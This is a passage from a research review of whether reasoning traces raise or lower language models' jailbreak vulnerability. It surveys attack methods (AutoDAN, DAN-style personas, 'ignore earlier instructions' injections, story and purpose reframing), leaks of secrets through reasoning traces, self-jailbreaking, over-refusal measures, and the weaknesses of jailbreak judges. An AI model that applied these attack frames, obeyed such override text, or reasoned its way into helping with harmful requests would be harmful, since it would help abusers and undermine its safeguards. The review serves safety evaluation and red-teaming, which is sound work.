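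Yang also ran the attacks on HarmBench, but the AutoDAN figures are identical to those for AdvBench except for one that differs by 0.1 points, almost certainly because of a copying error. Yang used 400 HarmBench requests, so every success rate should be a multiple of 0.25%, which rules out the reported 82.9%. That rate is possible with AdvBench's 520 requests, so the AdvBench figures are probably the real ones.

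If we exclude the suspect figures and add two commercial models that have the same switch, there are 44 comparisons. The success rate rose with reasoning in 37, fell in four and stayed the same in three. In one of the four, AutoDAN's success rate on the commercial version of Qwen fell from 38.3% to 29.2%.

The pattern is fairly consistent, but the open models are small, and most of the attacks don't reframe the request. Yang's results for DeepSeek's distilled models are less useful, because those models have no official switch for turning reasoning on or off and Yang compared them with ordinary chat models. AutoDAN succeeded 58.6% of the time against a distilled Llama model and 0.25% of the time against Meta's Llama chat model, but the two models differ in much more than reasoning.

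Yang counted a reply as harmful only if three judge models all labelled it harmful. But the judges' instructions include a sample answer with its reasoning trace attached. If the judges' input in the real tests also included traces, they may have labelled some replies harmful because of text in the trace, even when the final answer was a refusal. That would inflate the success rates measured with reasoning on.

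Yang then made the trace begin with a promise to check the request and refuse if it was unsafe. AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 40.2% to zero, and explicit safety checks appeared in 69% of the Qwen3 models' traces, up from none. A plain instruction to give a safe answer lowered AutoDAN's success rate only to 21.5%. So reasoning doesn't have to make these models less safe, although Yang didn't report how often the altered models refused harmless requests.

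### A larger effect in distilled models

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided mismatched pairs by making DeepSeek's distilled models skip their reasoning traces while keeping the weights the same. The table gives success rates with reasoning off and then on.

| Distilled model | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.1% / 70.9% | 11.2% / 68.8% | 24.8% / 79.6% |
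| 8B | 3.6% / 32.3% | 10.2% / 65.0% | 27.0% / 71.1% |
| 14B | 0.5% / 53.7% | 4.0% / 49.0% | 14.5% / 66.8% |

This is the strongest evidence that a reasoning trace can make a model less safe. The exact figures depend on the judge. With reasoning on, the 7B model's WildJailbreak rate was 64.4% under another judge. But the choice of judge can't account for a gap this large.

Reasoning did not seem to have a consistent effect on how much a disguise helped. The StrongREJECT requests are undisguised, while the WildJailbreak prompts use many kinds of disguise, including fiction and role-play. With reasoning off, the 7B model's rate was 22 points higher on WildJailbreak than on StrongREJECT, and with reasoning on it was only 9 points higher. For the 8B model the difference grew from 23 points to 39, and for the 14B model it barely changed. These comparisons are rough because the two sets contain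 different requests, but they suggest that reasoning made the models more likely to answer harmful requests in general.

Leaving reasoning off as a fix would hurt mathematical performance. Without its trace, the 7B model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 50.0% to 19.3%. Chen and colleagues instead trained each model to make its safety decision before the trace begins. They trained a small classifier to recognize which requests the model refused with reasoning off, and trained the model further so that its internal activations predicted the same decisions. The training requests included short ones with fictional and role-play pretexts.

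The reasoning trace was dangerous in the original models, but training removed most of the danger while keeping the trace. With reasoning on, the retrained 7B model answered 3.4% of StrongREJECT requests and 24.4% of WildJailbreak prompts, almost exactly the original model's rates with reasoning off. It still scored 46.0% on the competition problems. In a separate test, a version also trained on a second model's refusals refused 11.4% of ordinary harmless requests, up from 4.0%.

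### A change in willingness, not in judgment

Neither study measured how often a model refuses harmless requests with reasoning on and off. A model that answers everything more readily with reasoning on would look less safe in these tests, even if it could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones equally well.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured both how often models comply with harmful prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones. They gave four open models 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly disguised ones from WildJailbreak, and 2,885 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. For each prompt, they sampled 32 replies with reasoning and 32 without, and recorded whether most replies in each set were refusals.

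Turning reasoning on left the majority response unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning generally complied more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. No model got better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues argue that the outcome is mostly determined before these models reason. A simple classifier predicted it from the model's activations at the first token of the reasoning trace, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The token itself was almost useless for prediction, so the information was in the model's internal state.

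They also cut traces short, made the model answer, and measured how much eight answers from the same partial trace disagreed:

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of refusals, and the measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. But the models answered immediately after the cut, so the low average shows only that answers from the same partial trace agree with one another. The rest of the trace may still have changed them.

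A test on complete traces is more convincing. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. For 71% to 92% of these switches, the final answers showed no statistically significant shift. The other switches nearly always moved the answer in the expected direction, so real deliberation seems to happen in these models, but rarely.

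This is compatible with Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi's finding that different reasoning traces can lead to opposite answers. They selected requests on which the outcome varied, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all prompts, and on most prompts the outcome varies little.

Switching a model's reasoning on and off also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that even with reasoning switched off, these models write longer replies than ordinary chat models and use some reflective phrases typical of reasoning. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), the switch also changed the output format, the allocation of tokens and the rule for when to stop. That study found a striking effect of reasoning on a Qwen model's response to an attack, but a later rerun with the same model didn't reproduce it.

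### Related models with and without reasoning

Most reasoning models have no setting that turns reasoning off, so researchers often compare a reasoning model with a related chat model. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) made this comparison for three model families, using 35 attack tests and three samples of each prompt. Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the chat models.

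| Attack | Number of tests | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN-style persona | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Instructions to ignore earlier instructions | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Request for malicious software | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Request for web code that attacks a visitor | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Added suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
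| Tree of attacks | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |

The reasoning models' overall advantage depends on the mix of tests. It reverses if the seven categories count equally, with averages of 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. Neither the overall comparison nor the equally weighted one should be quoted as the effect of reasoning.

The persona result matters most here and is based on the most tests. The success rate was higher for the reasoning model than for the chat model in the Llama family (65.9% versus 59.6%) and the Qwen family (31.3% versus 26.1%), but nearly the same in the DeepSeek family (26.2% versus 26.0%). A small increase from reasoning is plausible, but the pairs are poorly matched. Qwen's chat model specializes in code, and the Llama pair compares NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter reasoning model with Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model.

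The result for tree of attacks, the attacker's search method, is much less reliable than its size suggests. The success rate rose from 3.7% to 81.5% in the DeepSeek family and from 40.7% to 81.5% in the Qwen family, but fell from 48.1% to 25.9% in the Llama family. All six percentages are multiples of 1/27, so each may come from as few as 27 replies.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that this attack exploits the reasoning process. A newer study, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that the attack depends on its many steps. It reports that 247 of the 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step of the search, so a well-chosen rewording often succeeded without further searching.

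*Chain-of-Lure* (2025) reports that story-based attacks worked on well-known reasoning models, which then justified the harmful answers in their reasoning traces. These results show that reasoning doesn't make a model immune, but they don't show what the same models would have done without it.

### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's models

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much reasoning two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, did, instead of turning it off. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a misleading instruction inserted, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned more.

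The researchers applied 35 published jailbreaks to 60 StrongREJECT requests and scored the worst 10% of replies to each request. Safety on this measure rose almost steadily with more reasoning. But when another model could rewrite the request up to 25 times, extra reasoning gave little protection, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts.

The rewrites often removed the visible bad intent and asked for related information, for instance as an educational comparison, so they are attacks that reframe the request's purpose. Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring, arguing that the information has innocent uses and that answering the rewritten request may therefore not break OpenAI's rules. This is a fair point about general information, but a purpose frame succeeds by finding a version of the request that the rules allow.

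Their account of what a model needs explains the difference well. The model has to separate instructions from other text, have rules that cover the case, know those rules, and apply them to an unfamiliar prompt. They claim only that longer reasoning helps with applying the rules. If a frame falls into a gap in the rules, the model can reason at length and still correctly conclude that the rules permit an answer.

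The best evidence for longer reasoning comes from an experiment in which forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
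|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The levels in between hardly differed, and there were only 20 successes per level, so exactly how the number of attempts changes with the level is uncertain. Still, the testers did not know which level was set and could write their own prompts, so the test resembles real misuse more closely than a fixed list of jailbreaks does.

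If reasoning protects a model, an attacker may try to prevent it. The researchers found a prompt that got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to mislead, while o1-preview resisted much better. A developer can watch for unusually short traces, but Chain-of-Thought Hijacking is meant to make the trace longer, so no single trace length is safe for every model.

### Longer reasoning in open models

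Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They set a budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens, cut off the trace when it reached the budget, and prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests, almost regardless of its reasoning budget. Longer reasoning helped more when attackers tried to extract a secret from the prompt. QwQ-32B, another Qwen reasoning model, kept the secret about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest. Wu and colleagues point out that the prompt in this test told the model exactly what to protect.

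The online shop's assistant is in the same position, because its prompt includes a rule against giving customers the discount code. More reasoning gives it more chances to notice that rule. A model that receives a request for a weapon inside a thriller may have no such rule in its prompt, and would then have to rely on its training. The harmful requests in this study were also undisguised, so it did not directly test the effect of frames.

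Chen and colleagues found that trace length did matter in the distilled models. On StrongREJECT, harmful answers became steadily rarer as they cut the limit from 1,024 tokens to almost nothing. On WildJailbreak, the rate of harmful answers stayed high until the limit reached about 32 tokens, then dropped sharply. For disguised requests, most of the increase in harmful answers may therefore come from the first few dozen tokens of reasoning. Wu and colleagues' smallest budget was 100 tokens, which could be too large to show this effect.

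Ri and colleagues also tested partial reasoning traces and traces forced past their natural end. Compliance generally rose with more reasoning up to the natural end in three models and fell in gpt-oss-20b. Reasoning past that point had little further effect.

### Newer models and harder cases

Extra reasoning helps most when the model has to work out that a request is harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the harmful purpose was scattered across a long text. As reasoning effort increased, safe replies rose from 7% to 60% and then 76%, and failures to identify the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. Cases where the model noticed the harm, gave a warning and helped anyway became only a little less common. More reasoning might also help against a long story that spreads its request over many scenes, although the experiment didn't use stories.

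Reasoning has mixed effects on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded slightly less often as reasoning effort increased, with rates of 19.4% at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts per task, the rate fell from 48.4% at low effort to 43.6% at high. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning on reasoning in Qwen-Flash raised the success rate in seven of the eight published comparisons. The researchers suggest that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the injected task but no better at spotting the attack.

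Reasoning can also fail to help when a model's only task is to detect attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) asked models to classify prompts as attacks or not, and every model did worse with reasoning on. The study used small amounts of reasoning, up to 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and the low setting for GPT models, so more reasoning might have produced a different result.

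### When the attacker can read the trace

Most of these experiments count only the final answer. Suppose the shop's assistant writes the discount code in its reasoning trace, notes that the code is secret, and refuses to give it in the final answer. The code stays secret only if the customer can't see the trace.

Wu and colleagues tested this by scoring the traces separately from the final answers. Longer traces more often contained something harmful in all three kinds of attack they tried. For harmful requests, the share of safe traces fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning budget grew, though the share of final answers that were refusals barely changed. For secrets in the prompt, the share of safe traces fell by about 60 points in one distilled DeepSeek model.

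They explain this with simple probability. If every token has at least a chance p of revealing something harmful, given that nothing harmful has appeared yet, then for a trace of L tokens

P(at least one harmful token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is 0.01%, the risk is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In real traces the risk per token isn't constant, since a model that has decided to refuse may write thousands of harmless tokens about why. The stronger part of the argument doesn't depend on p. Lengthening a trace can't remove text that has already appeared, so the risk can only stay the same or grow.

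Leaks from a reasoning trace vary in seriousness. A secret code is useful as soon as it appears, but a trace about a weapon may only mention the topic or sketch the beginning of an answer. A judge could count such a trace as unsafe even though it would help nobody.

Keeping the trace hidden reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a public competition, attackers got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons may also do harm before it writes any answer. For example, the shop's assistant could email the code to a customer and then refuse to reveal it in its answer. In Wu and colleagues' simulation of tool use during reasoning, the share of safe outcomes for Phi-4-Reasoning fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

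### Comparing the reasoning mechanisms

The table gives the closest available evidence for each way of producing reasoning. No two rows share both a model and an attack, so their effect sizes aren't comparable.

| Reasoning mechanism | Closest comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mistral 7B, with and without a request to check for safety | Role-play success fell from 72% to 8–17% | The prompt mentioned safety, so it tested more than reasoning |
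| Sampling several paths | None with these frames | Unknown | No sound study |
| Imitating traces | Distilled DeepSeek models, reasoning on and off | Disguised requests succeeded 44 to 55 points more often with reasoning | WildJailbreak mixes many tactics |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Persona success was 26.0% without reasoning and 26.2% with it | Different models |
| Training on written safety rules | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on and off | Fewer harmful answers with reasoning, but more refusals of harmless prompts | OpenAI also used reinforcement learning |

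The evidence is clearest for models that learned to reason by imitation, and it suggests that reasoning raises the jailbreak success rate. The models in that row learned from another model's traces and had little or no safety training of their own, so the result may not apply to every distilled model. After Chen and colleagues gave the same models extra training, they still reasoned and were much safer.

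Training on written rules, called deliberative alignment, has the most favorable evidence. The blind test of o1-preview and the result for gpt-oss-20b both support it. Of the four models Ri and colleagues tested, only gpt-oss-20b became more cautious with reasoning on. But no one has trained two copies of a model on the same requests, one with written rules and one with ordinary refusals, and then attacked both with the same stories and personas.

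*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that models diverge like this because extra reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. Models that are already robust would therefore gain the most. In the paper's experiments, step-by-step reasoning greatly improved robustness only in models that were robust enough to begin with, and differences in model size didn't explain the pattern. If this is right, developers who want reasoning to help against story-based attacks should first include some attacks in training.

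There seems to be no sound study that applies the same story, persona and reward frames to one model under prompted chain of thought, self-consistency and tree of thoughts. Wu and colleagues describe the security of self-consistency, which samples several reasoning paths and takes a vote, as largely unexplored. If the paths are independent, a majority vote would strengthen whichever tendency the model already has. With five paths, a 35% chance of a harmful answer on each path becomes about 24% after the vote, and a 65% chance becomes about 76%.

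Voting could still help some models. Pathmanathan and Huang didn't try majority voting, but in their tests it would have corrected many of the unsafe first replies. It might also have turned some safe replies into harmful ones. The effect of tree of thoughts would depend largely on how the program scores partial answers. If it rewards progress on the story, it may discard the one path in which the model questions the request.

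### A toy model of the disagreement

A small model can show how the same trace length could protect one system and expose another. It is only an illustration, and no experiment has measured its numbers. Suppose that at each step of a trace, a model accepts the frame for good with probability q, detects the harm for good with probability r, or stays undecided. If the trace is long enough for the model to decide, the probability that it complies is

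q + (1 − q − r)q + (1 − q − r)²q + … = q / (q + r)

If q is 2% and r is 6%, the model complies 25% of the time. If r is only 1%, it complies 67% of the time. Whether reasoning helps depends on how these figures compare with what the model would do without a trace. If it would comply with probability b when still undecided, then after n steps

P(comply) = [q / (q + r)] × [1 − (1 − q − r)ⁿ] + b(1 − q − r)ⁿ

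The table uses a value of 40% for b and 2% for q.

| Steps in the trace | r = 6% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 32% | 47% |
| 50 | 25% | 61% |
| No limit | 25% | 67% |

Both models start at 40% and differ only in how readily they notice harm at each step. A researcher who tested just one of them could therefore conclude that reasoning protects models (from the first) or that it does the opposite (from the second). Safety training could raise r. A good story could raise q by making the frame easy to accept, or lower r by hiding what the user would learn. The toy model also shows why longer reasoning can stop mattering, since further steps change almost nothing once a model has decided.

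Real models break its assumptions in several ways. The chances aren't constant, because refusal dilution would lower r as harmless reasoning accumulates. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that many traces begin with the decision nearly made, so few steps have much chance of changing it. A model may also detect the harm and later comply anyway, as in self-jailbreaking and the late drop in refusal that Yin and colleagues found. Raising r wouldn't be enough to prevent these last two failures, because the model had already detected the harm.

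## What counts as a successful attack, and how much harm it does

Suppose the shop's assistant writes the scene, and the clerk whispers "SPRING20" to a friend. The attack has worked if that is the current discount code, but not if the assistant made it up, since an invented code won't get the customer a discount. A judge who doesn't know the real code can't tell which happened from the text alone.

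Many framed answers are hard to score for harm. A thriller may discuss poison at length without giving usable instructions, or it may include a correct recipe in a dull paragraph. In Yong and Bach's examples, a model writes in its reasoning trace that a crime is illegal and then helps with it. A judge that reads the trace may mistake the warning for a refusal.

### What each kind of judge requires

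The simplest judge is a program that searches replies for common refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts every reply without one as a success. It therefore counts evasive replies, like those GPT-4o gave under a persona, as successes.

Many researchers instead use a language model as the judge. It reads the request and the reply, then applies the criteria in its instructions. One judge may count any breach of a company's usage policy as a success, another may require harmful content, and another may accept any reply that complies with the request. The industry group MLCommons uses a single calibrated model to give each reply a yes-or-no verdict in a test that combines text and images.

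Several judges can also vote. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote catches about 90% of the harmful replies and flags 10% of the harmless ones. Requiring all three to agree, as in Yang's tests of the Qwen3 models, flags fewer than 1% of the harmless replies but catches only 51% of the harmful ones. Real judges' errors overlap, because a lurid story can mislead every model, and voting can't remove errors they all share.

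Another option is to write separate questions for each request. FORTRESS, a set of 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts from Scale Labs, includes four to seven yes-or-no questions per prompt. For the shop, one question could be whether the reply contains the current code, which would settle the "SPRING20" case. But someone who knows the right answer has to write the questions.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, remove the story before judging the answer. One language model splits the reply into short passages, and another picks out those that bear on the original request. Two more models score the selection from 0 to 1 for relevance and conciseness, and their comments guide the next selection. The overall quality is

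quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

where β sets the penalty for leftover padding. When the quality stops improving, a final model looks only at the selected passages and decides whether they completely answer the original request. A reply that shows willingness but leaves out the substance doesn't count.

To test JailMeter, the researchers used 11 jailbreak methods to put 60 harmful questions to GPT-4o mini. They discarded replies that contained refusal phrases and labeled 330 of the others by hand. The published results imply that only 73 of the 330, or 22%, were real successes, though a keyword judge would have counted nearly all 330 as successes. The table compares JailMeter with six other judges. Its last column is calculated from the published error rates.

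| Judge | What it looks for | Accuracy | Real successes it found | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter, then Llama Guard | Breach of Meta's safety policy | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific, convincing content without a refusal | 80.9% | 25.7% | 8% |
| JailMeter | Complete answer to the original request | 97.3% | 94.5% | 22% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | Clear, harmful content | 80.3% | 84.9% | 35% |
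| Model scoring policy violations | Breach of OpenAI's usage policy | 75.2% | 72.6% | 35% |
| Model scoring harm | Harmful, illegal or unethical content | 69.4% | 75.3% | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar | Willing reply | 29.1% | 98.6% | 92% |

So the reported success rate for essentially the same replies could be anywhere from 0% to 92%, depending on the judge. Differences this large can easily exceed the effect of a story or a reasoning trace, so comparing success rates from papers with different judges is close to meaningless.

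Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's quality here, because a judge that always answered "no" would be right 77.9% of the time. The judge that found no successes got that same score, and StrongREJECT did only slightly better, at 80.9%.

The comparison favored JailMeter, because the researchers labeled the replies by the same standard that JailMeter applies. If a reply gave three dangerous facts but left out a fourth, JailMeter could count it as a failure and HarmBench's classifier could count it as a success, and each would be right by its own standard. All the replies also came from one model. The researchers also report that JailMeter was 100% accurate on 100 harmless instructions, but the correct label was "success" every time, so a judge that labeled every reply a success would have scored the same.

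JailMeter provides better evidence that removing the story helps. Its final model scored 87.9% when it judged whole replies, 90.9% after one round of selection, and 97.3% with the full loop. Much of JailMeter's advantage over other judges comes from careful instructions to the final model, and most of the rest comes from removing irrelevant text.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues then used a smaller version of JailMeter to recheck the 11 methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Some methods did far worse than their inventors had reported. These methods often reword or split up the request, and the new version can differ so much that a helpful reply to it doesn't answer the original request. Some small models also resisted attacks better than large ones because they couldn't follow the complicated prompts. A low success rate can therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than good safety training.

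### Trigger words in the test sets

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate can be misleading if the requests are unrealistic. Few people who want help with a crime would name the crime and add that they don't want to get caught. Yet Golchin and Wetter (2026) report in *Intent Laundering* that such wording is common in AdvBench and HarmBench. They call these words and phrases "triggering cues" and suspect that models refuse requests more because of the cues than because of the intent behind them.

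GPT-5.1 rewrote the requests in neutral language and moved real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a game, while keeping the harmful purpose. Under separate instructions, it also judged the replies. A reply to a rewritten request counted as a success only if it was both unsafe and practical in the real world. The table gives average success rates for ten models. The last column shows the rates when GPT-5.1 had several chances to improve rewrites that failed.

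| Test set | Original wording | First rewrite | Repeated rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% | 91.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% | 98.0% |

On AdvBench, the first rewrite raised the success rate from 2.4% to 79.7% against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 1.9% to 82.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on the cues. The pyrotechnics question, which o3 answered or refused depending on its tone, makes this believable. But the rewrites also added a fictional setting, which is a story frame. The experiment didn't test neutral wording without fiction, so it can't show how much of the increase came from removing the trigger words and how much from adding the story.

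The judge is another reason for caution. GPT-5.1 rated 98.9% of GPT-4o mini's unsafe replies to the first AdvBench rewrites as practical. In JailMeter's test, people found a complete answer in only 22% of GPT-4o mini's non-refusals. The attacks were different, so both figures could be right, but a second judge should check the replies before anyone relies on the 88% figure. The experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning, because the researchers turned it off or down in the models that had a setting for it.

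Even so, the results change how to read published success rates. A 2% success rate on direct AdvBench requests shows that a model recognizes blatant requests, but doesn't establish that it would refuse harmful requests in more neutral wording. Researchers usually soften the wording of a blatant request when they put it into a story, so part of the increase they attribute to the story may come from the softer wording. A fair baseline would use the same neutral wording without the story.

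Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's requests are near-duplicates of others at a similarity threshold of 0.95, where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.9, removing duplicates leaves only 207 of the 520 requests. For a success rate near 50%, the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 520 separate requests and about 7 with 207. Small differences in success rate on AdvBench are therefore less certain than they would be with 520 separate requests.

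### Rarer successes, more detailed answers

A vague outline and a full set of instructions count equally toward a success rate. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju instead graded replies from 0 to 3. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, argue that the distinction matters especially for reasoning models, because reasoning may make successful attacks rarer but more harmful.

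They define the harm of a text with K topics as

H = Σ f(k) × h(k)

where f(k) is how dangerous topic k is and h(k) is how much detail the text gives about it. The expected harm from an attack is then

expected harm = V × H_d

Here V is the share of what the model is willing to write that people would consider dangerous, and H_d is the average harm of that dangerous material. On this account, each step of reasoning gives the model another chance to notice danger, which lowers V. Each step also lets the model work out more of the answer, which raises h and therefore H_d.

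Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 10% of the time without reasoning and each successful answer has a harm of 3. The expected harm per attempt is 0.30. If reasoning lowers the success rate to 6% but doubles the harm of each successful answer, the expected harm rises to 0.36 even though fewer attacks succeed.

Lu and colleagues describe this trade-off clearly in mathematical terms, but they don't establish that it occurs. Their proof assumes that reconsidering a topic can move it from "safe" to "dangerous" but never back. Self-jailbreaking goes in the other direction, since a model recognizes a crime and then talks itself into helping. They also assume that reasoning never reduces the amount of detail.

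Multiplying danger by detail is also a simplification. Half of a discount code is useless, and instructions missing a crucial step may be too. For harms like these, a little more detail could turn a useless response into a usable one, which strengthens the argument for measuring detail.

The experiments are directly relevant to story frames, because they used FicDetail, the attack that develops a fictional story over several messages. The researchers ran it on AdvBench against pairs of related models. GPT-4 gave each reply a harm score from 1 to 5. Separately, judges compared the two models' replies to the same request and chose the one that was more harmful and specific. Each model judge compared a pair six times, with the order alternating, and the majority decided. The result is a ratio:

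ratio = (wins + ½ × draws) / (losses + ½ × draws)

A ratio above 1 means the reasoning model's replies were more harmful. In the table, the reasoning model comes first in each pair.

| Models | Gave a helpful reply | Got the top harm score | Ratio, three model judges | Ratio, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview / GPT-4o | 99.4% / 100% | 71.2% / 87.7% | 1.12 to 1.46 | 1.73 |
| QwQ / Qwen2.5-32B | 97.6% / 100% | 73.4% / 85.3% | 0.77 to 1.11 | 1.06 |
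| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6% / 96.2% | 82.6% / 89.4% | 1.01 to 1.67 | not tested |

Reasoning barely reduced the number of helpful replies to this story attack. In the comparisons, reasoning models' answers tended to come out as more harmful, most clearly for o1-preview, though the human result for QwQ was close to a tie. But on the ordinary harm scores, the reasoning model in every pair got fewer top scores. Refusals can't explain that difference for o1-preview, which refused almost nothing.

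Lu and colleagues also compared replies with an automatic safety score, and o1-preview's replies got the higher score 9.38 times as often as GPT-4o's. By their own definition, this means o1-preview was safer, yet they count it as support for greater harm. They also asked ordinary chat models to reason step by step, and every model gave fewer helpful replies. The text and the figure's caption interpret the ratio for the severity of those replies in opposite ways, so that result doesn't support either conclusion.

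### The DeepSeek-R1 assessment

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early study of DeepSeek-R1, gives the argument firmer support. It compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 with the Llama model it came from. Disguised requests succeeded less often against the reasoning model in each pair. The success rates were 73.9% for R1 and 84.6% for V3, and 74.6% for the distilled model and 82.1% for Llama. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest rate, at 56.6%.

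To measure severity, the researchers kept only the harmful requests that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. Two reward models, which predict how helpful people would find a reply, generally scored the reasoning models' answers higher. In a simulated phishing conversation, R1 scored 3.78 out of 5 for persuasion, compared with 2.58 for V3.

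These results fit the pattern of attacks succeeding less often but producing more harmful answers when they do. But the reward models may have favored long, well-organized replies whether or not the extra text would help a criminal. R1 also didn't refuse more often than V3 on every test. It gave safe answers to only 7.4% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 14.6% for V3.

The same assessment found R1's traces more worrying than its final answers. GPT-4o judged both using the same instructions. The table gives the share of each that GPT-4o rated safe, with answers first and traces second.

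| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 51.6% / 48.5% | 46.0% / 40.4% |
| Cyberattacks | 7.4% / 4.8% | 22.3% / 20.2% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 49.6% / 38.9% | 43.2% / 35.0% |
| Disguised requests | 33.2% / 18.9% | 28.7% / 15.3% |

The gap was widest for disguised requests, at 13 to 14 percentage points. Zhou, Liu and colleagues describe two ways it arose. In the more serious cases, the model worked out part of a harmful answer, then concluded that it shouldn't help and refused. For example, when a user asked how to break into the United Nations' computer network, the trace listed techniques before the refusal.

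In the milder cases, the model noticed the danger early and used the rest of the trace to look for a safe alternative. When one user wanted to get past plagiarism checkers, for example, the model discussed honest ways to paraphrase in its trace. Some of the gap may therefore come from traces that only mention a forbidden topic.

R1 dates from early 2025, but Struppek and colleagues jailbroke DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro almost every time, so DeepSeek doesn't seem to have fixed the larger problem.

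### How current scores are built

Two public scores from late 2026 measure safety in different ways. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards, based on single-message and multi-message jailbreaks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%, in the same order.

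These figures are easy to understand, but a model could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss chemistry at all. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore covers both harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of danger. It is the mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, weighted toward refusals.

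If refusing harmful requests counted for two-thirds of the score in an ordinary weighted average, a model that refused everything would get 67 out of 100. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would get about 92. Giving refusals more weight would reduce the penalty for refusing harmless requests, such as those from a chemistry teacher.

The index combines five evaluations. Four adapt public tests, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench, and Artificial Analysis built the fifth to check whether models still refuse when attacked with common adversarial techniques. The index tests commercial models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, since a motivated attacker could do the same. A difference between a commercial model and an open one may therefore come from safeguards outside the models rather than from the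 models' own refusals.

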